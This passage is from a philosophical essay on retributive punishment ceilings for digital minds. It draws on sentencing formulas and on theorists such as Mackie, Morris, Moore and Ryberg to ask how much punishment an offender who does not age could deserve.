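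Those two conditions could still permit very severe punishments. Reiman allows that torture might be justified if it were necessary to prevent something worse. The minimum punishment in his range may be a bigger problem for digital offenders. He argues that thirty years in prison, from the age of twenty to fifty, cannot trivialise a murder because they take up most of an adult life. For a mind that does not age, thirty years might be a tiny fraction of its life, so a retributivist could say that the minimum sentence should rise accordingly. One reply is that thirty years of confinement take just as long to live through, however many years follow.

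The appeal to civilisation also has to persuade people who think justice matters more. Markel defends the Illinois governor who commuted every death sentence in the state in 2003, arguing that retributive justice itself depends on modesty and dignity in how the state punishes. A retributivist may find this argument easier to accept, because she does not have to give up any justice for another value.

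### How the ceiling rises with the crime

Even if everyone accepted the talion as a ceiling, that ceiling would vary with what the offender did. Suppose a man confines 500 people in a private prison for two years each. If he had confined only one, equal return would limit his own confinement to two years. With 500 victims, the limit depends on how the court combines the wrongs.

Adding the victims' losses gives 1,000 years. Counting only the most serious wrong gives two years, since no victim lost more than that. Courts that sentence people for several offences usually choose something in between. Ashworth and Wasik (2017), in *Sentencing the Multiple Offender*, describe two formulas that judges can use. Both count the most serious offence in full. A traditional German model then adds roughly half the total for all the others, while a Swedish model counts the second offence for half, the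 third for a third, and so on.

These formulas are for ordinary sentences but can also be applied to equal return. For the private prison, the German formula gives 2 + ½ × 998 = 501 years, and the Swedish formula gives 2 × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/500), or about 13.6 years.

Now suppose someone torments 10,000 digital minds for two subjective years each. The table shows the ceiling on punishment in both cases, in years of equal treatment or of a penalty the court considers equally bad.

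| How the court combines the wrongs | 500 people confined for two years each | 10,000 digital minds tormented for two years each |
|---|---|---|
| Gravest single wrong only | 2 years | 2 years |
| Swedish formula | 13.6 years | 19.6 years |
| German formula | 501 years | 10,001 years |
| Adding all the wrongs | 1,000 years | 20,000 years |

All four methods give two years for a single victim, but they differ enormously for 10,000. Under the Swedish formula, doubling a large number of victims adds only about 1.4 years, and the sentence for a billion victims would total less than 43 years. The German formula only roughly halves the sum, so its ceiling still grows almost in proportion to the number of victims.

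The figures for digital minds are also valid only if the court can count the victims. If the offender subjected 10,000 identical copies of one mind to identical torment, it is not obvious whether he wronged 10,000 victims or one. A court that added up the wrongs would have to choose between ceilings of 20,000 years and two years.

English judges follow the totality principle rather than a formula. It requires the whole sentence to reflect all the offending while being "just and proportionate". Ashworth and Wasik complain that this phrase leaves the difficult questions unanswered. They would normally keep the total within the sentencing range for the most serious offence. Courts rarely exceed the guideline ranges anyway, and in 2014 they did so in 3 per cent of domestic burglary cases. *Sentencing multiple-versus single-offence cases*, an analysis of data from England and Wales, found that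 facing several charges instead of one did not significantly predict a custodial sentence.

### Should a court add the wrongs together?

One argument for adding is that every victim counts. If each of the 500 prisoners has a right to equal return, as Reiman's theory suggests, a two-year sentence gives equal return for the wrong done to only one of them. Sentencers told the Sentencing Council (2022), which writes the guidelines for England and Wales, that they can find it hard to make the final sentence reflect how serious the offending against each victim was.

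Discounts for multiple crimes also mean that a man caught after each crime will serve far longer in total than a man who commits the same crimes before he is caught. But what someone deserves should presumably depend on what he did, not on when a court sentences him. Bennett (2017), in *Retributivism and Totality*, calls this the Fittingness Problem. Ashworth and Wasik admit that the discount is hard to justify in either retributive or deterrent terms. Michael Tonry, in an abstract reproduced in the American Judges Association's *The Multiple Offense Paradox* (2016), says that retributive theories provide little guidance for sentencing people convicted of several offences.

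The usual argument against adding sentences together relies on less serious crimes. Oxford Law Blogs gives the example of a 25-year-old who has committed 100 burglaries, each of which would merit six months in prison, for a total of fifty years. Most people think that a series of lesser offences should not earn a longer sentence than a much graver crime, and Ashworth and Wasik consider this intuition a reasonable starting point for the totality principle. The argument gives far less protection to someone who has tormented 10,000 minds, because each of his crimes is already very grave.

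Other arguments for a discount depend on the length of a human life. The burglar might receive mercy because his sentence would take up too many of his best years. Ashworth and Wasik think an offender should in principle be able to serve the total sentence within his lifetime, and they cite the right to human dignity in support. But a mind that does not age has no best years to lose and could serve a sentence of any length. A different argument is that a man sentenced for all his crimes at once never had the warning that an earlier conviction would have given him. That could be true of a digital offender too, but Ashworth and Wasik doubt it justifies much of a discount, because offenders sentenced this way usually knew they were committing crimes.

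Bennett's own argument doesn't depend on how long the offender lives. He thinks a community has to dissociate itself from a wrong, because carrying on as if nothing had happened would be a way of going along with it. One response can do this for many wrongs. Bennett imagines meeting Henry Kissinger at a reception while believing that Kissinger is guilty of numerous wrongs. Simple friendliness would be compromising, but responding to each wrong separately would be strange, so he would need one way of behaving that took account of them all. For Bennett, a proportionate response is roughly the smallest disturbance to normal relations that avoids going along with the wrong, and doing more would be vindictive. On this view, a few decades in prison might be enough even for the man who tormented 10,000 minds.

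A strict defender of the talion could reject Bennett's argument. Bennett does not think that wrongdoers simply deserve to suffer, and he calls that view a caricature of retributivism. But someone who holds it, and who thinks the wrongdoer should suffer as much as the victims did, has no obvious reason to let one response cover all 500 victims. Bennett claims only to have shifted the burden of proof onto those who see a conflict between discounts and desert.

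Retributivists could instead propose an absolute maximum, one of the strategies that *Multiple-Offense Sentencing Discounts* (2017) discusses. *Retributivism and Multiple Offending* examines a similar proposal, which combines a ceiling for each type of crime with a preference for punishing as little as possible, and finds it theoretically flawed. A maximum of this kind would solve the problem of numbers, but retributivists would have to justify it separately, because equal return doesn't imply one.

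If a court adds the wrongs together, punishment still has a ceiling, but the ceiling rises with every victim. The tormentor of 10,000 minds, for example, could deserve no more than 20,000 years. If the court refuses to add them, the ceiling depends on the worst single wrong, which could also be enormous. Someone who ran one digital mind at a thousand times human speed and tormented it for two calendar years would have made it suffer for two thousand years. Equal return would then permit two thousand years of suffering as punishment.

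## Desert as a ceiling and not a command

A court that may impose two thousand years of suffering does not have to impose any of it. Whether it has a reason to impose any depends on which principles about desert its members accept. Mackie's negative, permissive and positive principles each have one version about whom to punish and another about how much to punish them.

| Principle | Whom to punish | How much |
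|---|---|---|
| Negative | You must not punish the innocent | You must not punish the guilty beyond what is proportionate |
| Permissive | You may punish the guilty | You may punish them up to the proportionate amount |
| Positive | You ought to punish the guilty | You ought to give them the proportionate amount |

Someone who accepts the first two principles and rejects the third treats desert only as a ceiling. If 2,000 years would be proportionate to a murder, a court must not impose 2,001, but it needs a reason other than desert to impose any term. Reiman's range of just punishments also makes the maximum optional, but it includes a minimum.

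### Why the limit is easier to defend than the duty

Mackie argues that the principles need different defences. Individual rights explain why it is wrong to punish the innocent. A person who violates other people's rights cannot fairly claim the same rights for himself, which explains why others may punish him. But neither point shows that his guilt is a reason to punish him.

Mackie then rejects the usual arguments for a duty to punish. One is that a criminal owes society a debt. If Jones owes Smith $10, throwing $10 away would hurt Jones as much as handing it to Smith, but it would not repay Smith. Suffering that does society no good can't repay society either. Another argument is that a criminal gains an unfair advantage over people who obey the law, which punishment removes. On that theory, a businessman who broke the speed limit to reach a meeting and won a $100,000 contract there should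 pay a $100,000 fine, while someone who murdered a man for $1 should pay $1. Respect for the offender's dignity is a good reason to limit his punishment, but Mackie can't understand how punishing him for his wrongdoing would enhance his dignity.

He also concedes that the version of the negative principle about amounts, which a punishment ceiling depends on, needs further explanation, but he leaves that problem aside. Rights may protect an innocent man from all punishment, but showing that a murderer keeps his right against the 2,001st year of punishment takes another argument. Ryberg, in *Retributivism and the (Lack of) Justification of Proportionality*, doubts that retributivists have one.

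### Separating the aim of punishment from its limits

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the ceiling-only view its best-known structure in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). He separated the general aim that justifies having a system of punishment from the rules that determine whom to punish and how much. Someone can therefore hold that punishment aims to reduce crime while desert governs its distribution. Similarly, a state raises taxes to pay for hospitals, but a tax officer may not take more than a person owes even if a hospital is short of money.

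Hart also criticised what he called the definitional stop. Critics charged that people who justified punishment by deterrence would have to punish the innocent, and some replied that harming an innocent person would not count as "punishment". This reply leaves open whether the state may harm that person under another name. Critics have since accused retributivists of the same move, because they count only hardship inflicted on purpose as punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that retributivists can still accept a duty to justify the side effects. Digital punishment would make the dispute more pressing, since an operator could call a thousand years of isolation a side effect of secure storage and not count it as part of the sentence.

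Lippke (2013), in *Some Surprising Implications of Negative Retributivism*, argues that even if desert only limits the pursuit of crime reduction, it restricts what a state may make a crime and what kinds of beings it may punish, as well as the length of sentences. The limit on what may be a crime presumably follows from the ban on punishing the innocent, because a law against blameless conduct would let courts punish people who had done nothing wrong. The limit on what kinds of beings may be punished would exclude any digital mind that was not morally responsible, however much harm it had caused.

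Lippke adds a third constraint, against degradation. The state must not treat offenders as non-moral beings or let punishment erode their capacity for moral responsibility. Like Kant's ban on maltreatment, this could rule out a punishment that desert would allow. Centuries of pain or isolation would probably destroy that capacity in a mind like ours. An operator might try to prevent this by restoring the prisoner's faculties from a backup every year. The capacity would survive, but an operator who repaired a mind only so that it could go on suffering would not seem to be treating it as a moral being.

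### The least severe sentence that will do

*Towards Principled Sentencing* (Morris, 1977) combines a principle of parsimony, which requires the least restrictive sanction necessary to achieve defined social purposes, with a principle of desert, which forbids any sanction greater than the offender deserves for his crime or series of crimes. Suppose again that the shop robber deserves at most five years. He gets two years if that would achieve everything that five would. If achieving those purposes would take at least eight years, he still gets only five, and the public bears the remaining risk.

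American federal law similarly requires courts to impose a sentence "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" (quoted by the Center for American Progress, a think tank). Frase (2003), in *Limiting Retributivism*, finds some version of Morris's approach in the sentencing systems of almost all American states.

The amount of punishment that parsimony allows depends on how much punishment achieves, and Morris doubted that it achieved much. He thought deterrence had failed because the authorities caught and convicted too few offenders to make the threat credible. He cited a statistical study in which locking up every adult felon for five years would have prevented only 4 per cent of crime in the area, though the study did not measure deterrence. He also rejected coerced reform as a reason to extend a sentence. In 1964 he had already argued that the state should take no more power over a criminal's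 life than it would if reforming him were not one of its purposes.

Morris's followers disagree about what should happen when punishment would serve none of these other purposes. Alschuler (2003), in *The Changing Purposes of Criminal Punishment*, reports that Morris and the Stanford scholar Herbert Packer thought desert could never justify punishment and should only limit it. On that view, an offender whose punishment would achieve nothing should go free. Frase, however, says desert occasionally sets a lower limit too. Robinson (2003), in *The A.L.I.'s Proposed Distributive Principle of 'Limiting Retributivism'*, examined a similar model text from the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that drafts model statutes. The text lets courts rely on other aims only to the extent that those aims achieve their stated goals. Robinson argues that it will not mean in practice what its utilitarian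 supporters expect, and in his subtitle he asks whether it differs from pure desert at all. If desert determines the sentence whenever the other aims fail, an offender whom nothing can deter or reform gets the full deserved term. A digital offender's punishment could therefore depend on whether his judges followed Packer or the Institute.

### Fixing the maximum first

A ceiling also fails if judges raise it whenever a longer sentence looks useful. McLeod cites an experiment by Monahan and Ruggiero (1980), whose subjects said how much punishment various offenders morally deserved. They thought an offender with a 20 per cent chance of reoffending deserved slightly more than one to two years, and one with an 80 per cent chance deserved almost five to six. But desert depends on what the offender has done, so a prediction about what he will do should not affect it.

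McLeod therefore proposes that judges decide the maximum sentence before they hear anything about future benefits. They would first consider evidence about the crime and the offender's culpability, such as his motive, his self-control and any pressure on him. They would also consider how harsh the possible penalties are, since prison terms have become so routine that courts may no longer notice their severity. If there were several offences, they would assess the deserved total as well as the punishment for each. They would record the maximum before asking what deterrence, public safety or reform requires. The final sentence could be lower than the maximum but never higher. She puts desert first partly because later events can reveal a wrong prediction about reoffending but not an inflated judgement of desert.

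One of her examples is Atdom Patsalis, whom an Arizona judge sentenced to 292 years for a string of burglaries in which nobody was hurt. The judge, who could have imposed fifteen years, admitted that the sentence was "incomprehensible" but wanted to send other people a message.

Lee (2024), in *Proportionalities*, supports the proposal but doubts that it goes far enough. McLeod would apply it mainly after trials, but about 95 per cent of American prosecutions end in guilty pleas. Prosecutors often get those pleas by threatening longer sentences. Paul Hayes, who had forged a cheque for $88.30, turned down an offer of five years and received life. Both scholars point out that a recorded ceiling could weaken such threats. However, a judge who must impose a mandatory sentence could only note that it exceeds what the offender deserves, and legislators might ignore the note.

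Lee's more basic objection is that a state could keep every sentence below the deserved maximum and still punish far too much. He would add two tests to the limit of desert. Under the first, which he calls wide proportionality, the benefits of using criminal law must outweigh the burdens it places on everyone. The second, necessity, is met only if nothing less intrusive would work. He insists that these tests supplement the limit rather than replace it, because a court that only weighed benefits against burdens could punish someone more than he deserved whenever the benefits were large enough.

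### What prolonged suffering would achieve

None of these works is about digital minds, so the following is an inference from them. Suppose a retributivist community has convicted the man who tormented 10,000 minds, and the most it may punish him is 20,000 years. If its members treat desert only as a limit and accept Morris's principle of parsimony, they must have a purpose for any suffering they impose and may impose no more than that purpose requires.

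Preventing him from reoffending requires secure confinement, which need not be unpleasant. The community could even pause the program that runs him, so that he experienced nothing. Reforming him might take some years of hardship, but that reason for hardship would end once he had changed, and Morris would not let reform lengthen the sentence anyway. A public verdict could condemn the crime, and it is hard to see what the nine-hundredth year of pain would add. The victims might want him to suffer, but Mackie points out that if victims' wishes set the penalty, criminals with vindictive victims would be punished more harshly than those with forgiving ones. That leaves deterring other people as the main possible reason for prolonged suffering.

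Deterrence can't be ruled out as a reason for longer sentences, because the crimes are so large. Suppose the community already imposes 100 years for such crimes and is considering 1,000. If it counts the offender's suffering equally with anyone else's, each longer sentence has to prevent at least 900 years of suffering on average. Another crime like his would cause 20,000 years of suffering, so the longer sentence would break even with a 4.5 per cent chance of preventing one. A community that gave less weight to the suffering of the guilty would accept a smaller chance.

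But 4.5 per cent is the extra chance beyond whatever 100 years already achieves. Someone willing to risk a century of suffering may not be deterred by a millennium, so the community would need evidence that the longer sentence would deter him. McLeod thinks judges should be exceedingly hesitant to punish for a purpose when they lack data on whether the punishment will achieve it. Deterrence also depends on what potential offenders believe, so a state could announce a thousand years and secretly impose none, much as the judge did with the films from the tropical island. Parsimony seems to favour this deception unless the lie itself would do serious harm, and a retributivist might see its support for deception as a reason to reject parsimony.

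American constitutional law contains a similar argument against pointless suffering. Lee describes a test under which a punishment is excessive if it advances no goal of punishment, but the Supreme Court accepts retribution as one of those goals. The argument works only if giving people what they deserve is not itself a goal, and positive retributivists think it is.

### The case for punishing up to the ceiling

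Kant imagined a people living on an island who agree to break up their society and scatter across the world. He argued that they must first execute the last murderer in their prison, so that he receives what his deeds deserve and the guilt for his crime does not cling to the people. Once the society has dissolved, there will be nobody left to deter and no legal order to protect. Anyone who still thinks the murderer should die seems to believe that desert is a sufficient reason to punish.

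In a digital version of Kant's example, a community is about to disband, and its last prisoner has 900 years left to serve. By running him at a thousand times human speed, the community could complete his sentence in about eleven months. Someone who treats desert only as a ceiling would see no reason to stay and do this, but on Kant's view, leaving early would be a serious failure of justice.

In *Justifying Retributivism*, Moore (1993) argues that offenders should be punished "because and only because" they deserve it. Deterring crime and comforting victims may be welcome side effects, but they are not part of the justification. So he would say that the 900 years do have a purpose, which is justice. He supports his view with Kant's island and Dostoyevsky's story of a nobleman who set his dogs on a child. Most people judge that such wrongdoers should suffer even if no good comes of it, and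 Moore thinks the best explanation of these judgements is that the principle of desert is true.

Mackie partly agrees about the psychology. He thinks most people would feel uneasy about punishing someone for the benefit of others unless they could also say that he positively deserved it. We also think that people who do great good deserve a reward, whatever the reward achieves. But he explains these attitudes as products of evolution. Resentment discourages further injuries, so natural selection favoured creatures that felt it, and members of a group benefited from resenting some injuries together. People would then feel that the last murderer must die whether or not any moral fact required it. The islanders would share the guilt for his crime by letting him go only if they already had a duty to punish him.

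Moore replies that two explanations can both be true. Physicists believe in protons partly because of their education, but protons still cause the traces that physicists see in cloud chambers. Similarly, upbringing might explain part of our reaction to a murderer, and his desert might explain the rest. The comparison helps only if desert can cause beliefs, which Mackie denies. David Dolinko, another critic, argued that a man in 1800 could have used Moore's method to argue that women were inferior, by listing the cases in which he felt sure discrimination was right. Moore admits that the method can lead to error, but says that eyesight can too, and that it still gives us good reason to believe what we see.

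Even if Moore is right about the island, the example is not enough to support the digital version. It concerns only whether a murderer should receive some serious punishment when nobody would benefit. Someone can be quite sure of that and have no clear intuition about whether the murderer should still be punished in year 899. Rosebury, in *The Intrinsic Good of Justice*, adds that if retributivists define justice in their own way, they should concede that a just punishment can still be morally wrong.

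Moore's principle also forbids excessive punishment, since it includes the words "only because". Knowles's *Unjustified Retribution* summarizes the principle as making desert both necessary and sufficient for just punishment. Once a prisoner has served all he deserves, another day in prison would be as undeserved as it would be for an innocent man. Positive and negative retributivists therefore have the same ceiling and must release him at the same moment. Like Dahan-Katz and Walen, Moore thinks that anyone who forbids undeserved punishment as a matter of retributive justice is already committed to the positive view. Mackie's appeal to rights is a way to avoid that commitment, at least for the innocent.

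A positive retributivist has a reason to impose every deserved year up to the ceiling, and needs some other reason to stop early. One such reason is that human prisons are expensive, and McLeod notes that a state may reasonably prefer to build schools or hospitals. Another is that long sentences hurt prisoners' families. A digital prison might cost little more than the electricity to run it, and a prisoner might experience two thousand years while his family waited two. Many of the practical reasons for leniency would then be gone, though mercy would still be possible.

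The two views also differ when nobody is sure where the ceiling is. Moore says a retributivist may hold that letting a guilty person go unpunished is exactly as bad as punishing an innocent one, or may share the common view that punishing the innocent is worse. The same choice arises over how much to punish. Suppose a court can't tell whether the tormentor's 10,000 identical copies count as one victim or 10,000, so that he deserves either two years or 20,000. If a year too few is as bad as a year too many, the court should impose the full 20,000 years if it thinks the higher figure is more likely than not. If a year too many is ten times as bad, it should do so only if it is more than about 91 per cent confident in the higher figure. A negative retributivist could sentence him to two years in either case, because on that view the court has no duty to give him all the punishment he deserves.

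## Objections that desert cannot set a ceiling

A court can sentence cautiously only if it has some idea of how much punishment an offender might deserve. Critics of retributivism argue that desert doesn't imply any particular amount of punishment, or at least not one that a court could use. If they are right, a retributivist community that wants to limit its punishments will have to find the limit outside retributivism.

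### Does a worse crime call for a harsher punishment?

Retributivists usually assume that worse wrongdoers should get harsher sentences. Ryberg breaks the reasoning into steps. The gravity of an offender's crime determines how much he deserves of what Ryberg calls the desert object, which is suffering on some theories and condemnation on others. Punishment gives him the desert object, so the graver his crime, the harsher his punishment should be.

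Ryberg rejects the last step, which follows only if two requirements hold. Under the Necessity Requirement, only a punishment of matching severity can give the offender what he deserves. Under the Sufficiency Requirement, punishment must always give him what he deserves.

Suppose two men commit the same robbery and one then develops a painful illness. If robbers simply deserve to suffer, the sick man has already had some of what he deserves and should get a shorter sentence than his partner. Theories based on condemnation have a similar problem, because a judge can condemn someone in words. The philosopher Antony Duff argues that prison is also needed as a penance, through which the offender comes to repent. Ryberg replies that equally guilty people may take different amounts of time to repent. If one repents after six months and another after eight, the first should leave prison two months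 earlier, and the court can express the rest of its condemnation in words.

Ryberg thinks this argument also applies to punishment ceilings, since they are supposed to rise with the gravity of the crime. But if the Necessity Requirement fails, some offenders should get less punishment than their crimes suggest, which doesn't threaten an upper limit. The Sufficiency Requirement matters more because, as Ryberg points out, if a year in prison fails to communicate the condemnation, there is still a reason to punish the offender again. A human prisoner who never takes in the message will eventually die, but a digital prisoner might remain unmoved for ten thousand years, and the reason to continue would be as strong as it was at the start.

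A retributivist could reply that an offender deserves the court's condemnation, whether or not he listens, or that he deserves the punishment itself. Ryberg accepts that both requirements would then hold, but answers that some influential theories, including von Hirsch's, do not work this way. His argument is therefore strongest against retributivists who treat punishment as a means of delivering something else. The others keep their ceiling, but they cannot derive the claim that worse crimes deserve harsher punishments from a deeper account of what punishment is for, so they have to assert it.

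### Deserved penalties that are not proportionate

Two philosophers who are not desert theorists have argued that a deserved penalty need not be proportionate. They start from a common formula in which the proportionate penalty equals the wrongness of the act multiplied by the offender's culpability. They then describe two ways to punish less than this amount.

On the lower range view, the deserved penalty is between half and three-quarters of the proportionate one. If the formula gives 2,000 units of punishment for a murder, the murderer deserves between 1,000 and 1,500. On the asymptotic view, penalties are proportionate up to a certain level of gravity, after which each increase in gravity adds less punishment. In the philosophers' example, a serious assault gets its full 1,000 units. Torture, though far worse, gets 1,200, and murder gets 1,375.

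The last two steps are 200 and 175 units. If later steps kept shrinking at that rate, no crime would ever reach 2,600 units. But shrinking steps do not always produce a maximum. The Swedish formula for multiple offences also adds less for each further crime, yet its total grows without limit, though very slowly. The two philosophers prefer a curve that always stays below some fixed penalty.

Both views assume that a court can work out the proportionate penalty first, so they are really proposals for lower ceilings. They still matter here because they set very different limits for enormous crimes. Suppose a court treats the torment of 10,000 digital minds as a single crime, with a proportionate penalty of 20,000 years. The lower range view would allow 10,000 to 15,000 years. The asymptotic view might allow only a few decades, depending on where the curve begins to flatten.

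One argument for these views is that justice cannot require the impossible, and nobody lives long enough to serve a proportionate sentence for killing tens of thousands of people. This argument would not hold for a mind that does not age. Another is that some proportionate penalties would be barbaric, and this applies equally to digital punishment. The philosophers also compare punishment with reward. Few people would insist that someone who saved five people from a fire deserves a reward a quarter larger than someone who saved four.

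Shelly Kagan considered a similar principle in *The Geometry of Desert* and found it implausible, because huge increases in wickedness would eventually make almost no difference to what a person deserved. Retributivists who share his intuition will reject the flattened curve, but those who accept the curve can refuse to impose a 20,000-year sentence without admitting that the offender gets less than he deserves.

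### The anchoring problem

Even if a court knows that a murder deserves 2,000 units of punishment, it still has to decide how much punishment a unit is. A penal scale needs an anchor, at least one crime whose punishment the court can fix without comparing it to other crimes. If the code specifies the ratios between penalties, one anchor is enough, but every sentence then depends on it. For example, making a shoplifter's term a hundred times longer would also raise a murderer's from 20 years to 2,000.

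*Desert, Democracy, and Sentencing Reform* (Ristroph 2006) describes von Hirsch's answer, which is to set upper and lower limits for the whole scale and place the ranked crimes between them. Prison capacity and other resources may influence these limits, while desert keeps the upper limit from being set too high.

This is workable where prisons are expensive and prisoners die. But digital prisoners might need little space and never die, so there would be no highest available penalty. A legislature could keep extending the scale without changing how crimes rank against each other. Desert would then be the main limit on the most severe punishments, but it could set that limit only if it already implied a rough absolute amount of punishment, which the anchor was supposed to supply.

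The best reply is that desert can rule out some punishments without picking out a single correct one. Yost (2021), in *Lowering the Boom*, compares proportionate sentences to shirts that fit. One shirt may have slightly long sleeves and another a slightly tight collar, and neither fits better than the other, but a shirt several sizes too big clearly doesn't fit. Similarly, someone can know that ten years is too long a sentence for pickpocketing without knowing exactly what a pickpocket deserves.

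It is harder to be confident that 2,000 years is too long a sentence for murder. Even if nearly everyone thinks it is, they formed their sense of what fits from punishments that end within a lifetime. A retributivist who wanted much longer sentences could say that this judgement reflects what people are used to. Her opponent could reply that the same is true of any intuition about what murderers deserve, including the ones that support retributivism.

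### Whether desert limits punishment in practice

Ristroph argues that judgements of desert are elastic. As American sentences became more severe, many people readily concluded that offenders deserved them. Some critics called long terms for repeat offenders and harsher punishments for juveniles undeserved, but many more people defended them as just deserts. By June 2005 the United States held more than 2.1 million people in prisons and jails, and the prison population had kept growing even as crime fell. Ristroph also calls desert opaque, because racial bias or disgust can influence a judgement that appears purely moral.

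This elasticity would be more dangerous with digital prisoners. People used to hundred-year sentences might see two hundred years as a modest increase, and no prisoner's death would limit how long sentences could become.

But harsh sentencing does not require an appeal to desert, as Gary Ewing's case showed. Lacey and Pickard (2015), in *The Chimera of Proportionality*, also report that Sweden adopted desert-based sentencing without the inflation in sentences that occurred in the United States and Britain.

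Lacey and Pickard do not credit the principle of desert for Sweden's restraint. They argue that proportionality requires a crime and its penalty to be equivalent in some way, but that this requirement has no practical effect unless people agree on what is equivalent or someone enforces a standard. People in early modern England could regard branding or whipping as equivalent to a crime because they lived in a hierarchical society with shared symbols and a religious basis for authority. Lacey and Pickard attribute the stable limits in Nordic countries today largely to economic and political institutions that give people more to gain from continued cooperation, since people are more willing to reconcile with an offender when they expect to benefit from living alongside him.

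A community that could switch off a digital prisoner might expect to gain very little from living alongside him, so the prospect of gain could fail to restrain punishment too. A small retributivist community with a common religion might have the agreement that proportionality requires, but people can also agree on severe penalties, as they did in early modern England.

Retributivists can reply that a moral limit may be real even if governments ignore it. Laws against theft don't stop every thief, but this doesn't show that theft is permissible. The historical evidence tells us more about how to protect a ceiling than about whether one exists. It suggests that a community should write down specific maximum punishments and give someone the power to enforce those limits, since a general commitment to desert is easy to reinterpret.

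*Proportionality as a Principle of Limited Government* (Ristroph 2005) proposes a limit on punishment that does not depend on desert. It argues that the state's power to punish a person arises only from specific conduct, and that respect for liberty requires any punishment to be proportionate to that conduct, whether the aim is retribution or deterrence. This limit would therefore restrain officials who had convinced themselves that a murderer deserved 2,000 years. But it relies on a liberal view of government that a retributivist community might reject, and someone would still have to decide how much liberty the state may take away for a given crime.

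### Measuring severity

Husak, in *The Metric of Punishment Severity*, defends retributivism but doubts that any single measure captures how severe a punishment is. Calories let us compare ice cream with pasta, but he finds no equivalent for punishments. Paul Robinson proposed "sanction units", one of which might be two weeks in prison or 160 hours of community service. Husak objects that it is unclear what these units measure. Offenders' preferences do not settle the matter either, since some would choose ten lashes over a $1,000 fine and others the fine.

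It is unclear whether a punishment's severity depends on how the offender experiences it. If a court puts a seven-foot man and a five-foot man in identical cells six feet high, the taller man will suffer more, and his punishment seems worse. But if one prisoner suffers less than another because he sleeps through much more of his sentence, it seems odd to say that he has lost less of his liberty. Punishment also condemns people, and some feel the stigma far more than others. Husak concludes that one punishment may be more severe than another in some respects and less severe in others, with no way to say which is more severe overall.

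Digital punishment would make it common for punishments to be hard to compare in severity, as with a year of intense pain and five hundred years of mild boredom. Accelerated sentences are also hard to compare with ordinary ones, because they are short by the clock but long for the person serving them. If there is no fact about which of two punishments is worse, there may also be no fact about whether one of them exceeds what an offender deserves.

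Husak's solution is to keep the principle of proportionality but give desert less weight in deciding what the state should do. A committed positive retributivist is unlikely to accept this. However, a ceiling does not need a single measure. If a murderer deserves at most twenty years of ordinary imprisonment, then two thousand years of the same imprisonment is excessive on any measure, because it is longer and no milder. For harder comparisons, a code could set separate limits on experienced years, intensity of pain, isolation and the number of copies. These limits would forbid some punishments that are not excessive overall, such as a very mild one slightly over the limit on years. A negative retributivist would accept this, because she has no duty to punish up to the ceiling.

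### Exceptions to the ceiling

A different problem arises if the community knows exactly where the ceiling is. Ryberg (2021), in *Retributivism and the Proportionality Dilemma*, imagines a murderer who deserves twenty years. Keeping him one extra day is the only way to prevent a terrorist attack that would kill thousands. It is hard to believe that he must be released, as an absolute ceiling would require. Many retributivists therefore allow exceptions when the consequences are bad enough.

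Retributivists who allow punishment to exceed desert when the consequences of staying within it are bad enough have to say how bad. If the threshold is the same for every excess, it will be either too low for imprisoning an innocent man for twenty years or too high for holding a murderer one day longer than he deserves. A sliding threshold, which rises with the size of the excess, avoids this problem. But Ryberg argues that theories of why people deserve punishment don't determine where that threshold lies, and that intuition is a poor guide to precise amounts.

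Anyone who believes that rights can give way in an emergency faces a similar problem, so it is not a special objection to retributivism. A sliding threshold would also give a digital prisoner some protection, because holding him for a thousand years longer than he deserved would require a far stronger reason than holding a human prisoner for an extra day.

### Leniency when the ceiling is uncertain

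These objections give a retributivist good reason to be unsure how much punishment anyone deserves. She can then argue that if punishing someone more than they deserve is a worse wrong than punishing them less, a court unsure of the ceiling should sentence below its best estimate.

Suppose a court must sentence a digital murderer and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that he deserves 15 years, a 50 per cent chance that he deserves 30, a 20 per cent chance that he deserves 100 and a 10 per cent chance that he deserves 2,000. A 30-year sentence has a 20 per cent chance of being 15 years too long, so its expected excess is 3 years. Its expected shortfall is 20 per cent of 70 years plus 10 per cent of 1,970 years, or 211 years. The table gives the results for each possible sentence.

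| Sentence | Expected excess | Expected shortfall | Total error if both count equally | Total error if excess counts ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 0 | 223 | 223 | 223 |
| 30 years | 3 | 211 | 214 | 241 |
| 100 years | 52 | 190 | 242 | 710 |
| 2,000 years | 1,762 | 0 | 1,762 | 17,620 |

If a year too many is as bad as a year too few, the court should impose 30 years, which is also the figure it thinks most likely. If it is ten times as bad, the court should impose 15, and the answer changes at four times as bad. Replacing the 2,000-year possibility with one of two million years would not change either result, because it would add the same amount to the shortfall for each of the three shorter sentences.

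This protection depends on treating an error twice as large as twice as bad. Suppose the court instead treats it as four times as bad. Even if it still gives excess ten times the weight of shortfall, the best sentence rises to about 55 years. If the longest sentence that might be deserved is two million years, the best sentence rises to about 22,000. A retributivist who finds a vast shortfall especially terrible could therefore impose an enormous punishment that she thinks is probably undeserved.

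The argument also needs a reason to treat excessive punishment as worse than insufficient punishment. Criminal courts already treat convicting the innocent as worse than acquitting the guilty, since they require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. But that principle concerns guilt and may not extend to the length of a guilty person's sentence. Ryberg says that he knows of no principled argument, based on justice, for treating the upper limit as stricter than the lower one, although he mentions a 2013 paper by Göran Duus-Otterstrom as a possible exception. *Retributivism and Severity* (Duus-Otterstrom 2024), a later survey of retributive sentencing, includes punishment under uncertainty among the theory's debates.

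Yost finds shortcomings in Duus-Otterstrom's case for leniency and offers another that does not assume that punishing too much is worse than punishing too little. He relies on the Minimal Invasion Principle, which requires a state to pursue a legitimate aim in the least invasive way available. If, as far as anyone can tell, a three-year sentence is as proportionate as one a month longer, the court must impose three years. Even a positive retributivist can accept this, because the shorter sentence gives the offender what he deserves just as well.

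The same reasoning might seem to reduce every sentence to nothing, one month at a time. Yost replies that a judge can still be confident that some sentences are too short, even if the boundary is vague. But this also means his principle permits only small reductions. He thinks a range from probation to twenty years would be too wide for every sentence in it to be proportionate. His principle therefore could not justify reducing a sentence from 2,000 years to 15.

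Kolber (2018), in *Punishment and Moral Risk*, draws a much stronger conclusion from uncertainty, arguing that reasonable retributivists cannot justify punishment by their own standards. He lists nine propositions that a typical retributivist must believe before punishing someone, including that people have free will, that suffering is an appropriate response to wrongdoing, that this defendant committed the act and that the sentence is proportionate. If each is 95 per cent likely and they are independent, the chance that all nine are true is 63 per cent, well below the certainty that courts usually require for guilt. Kolber thinks consequentialists are less vulnerable because they also count the harm of failing to punish.

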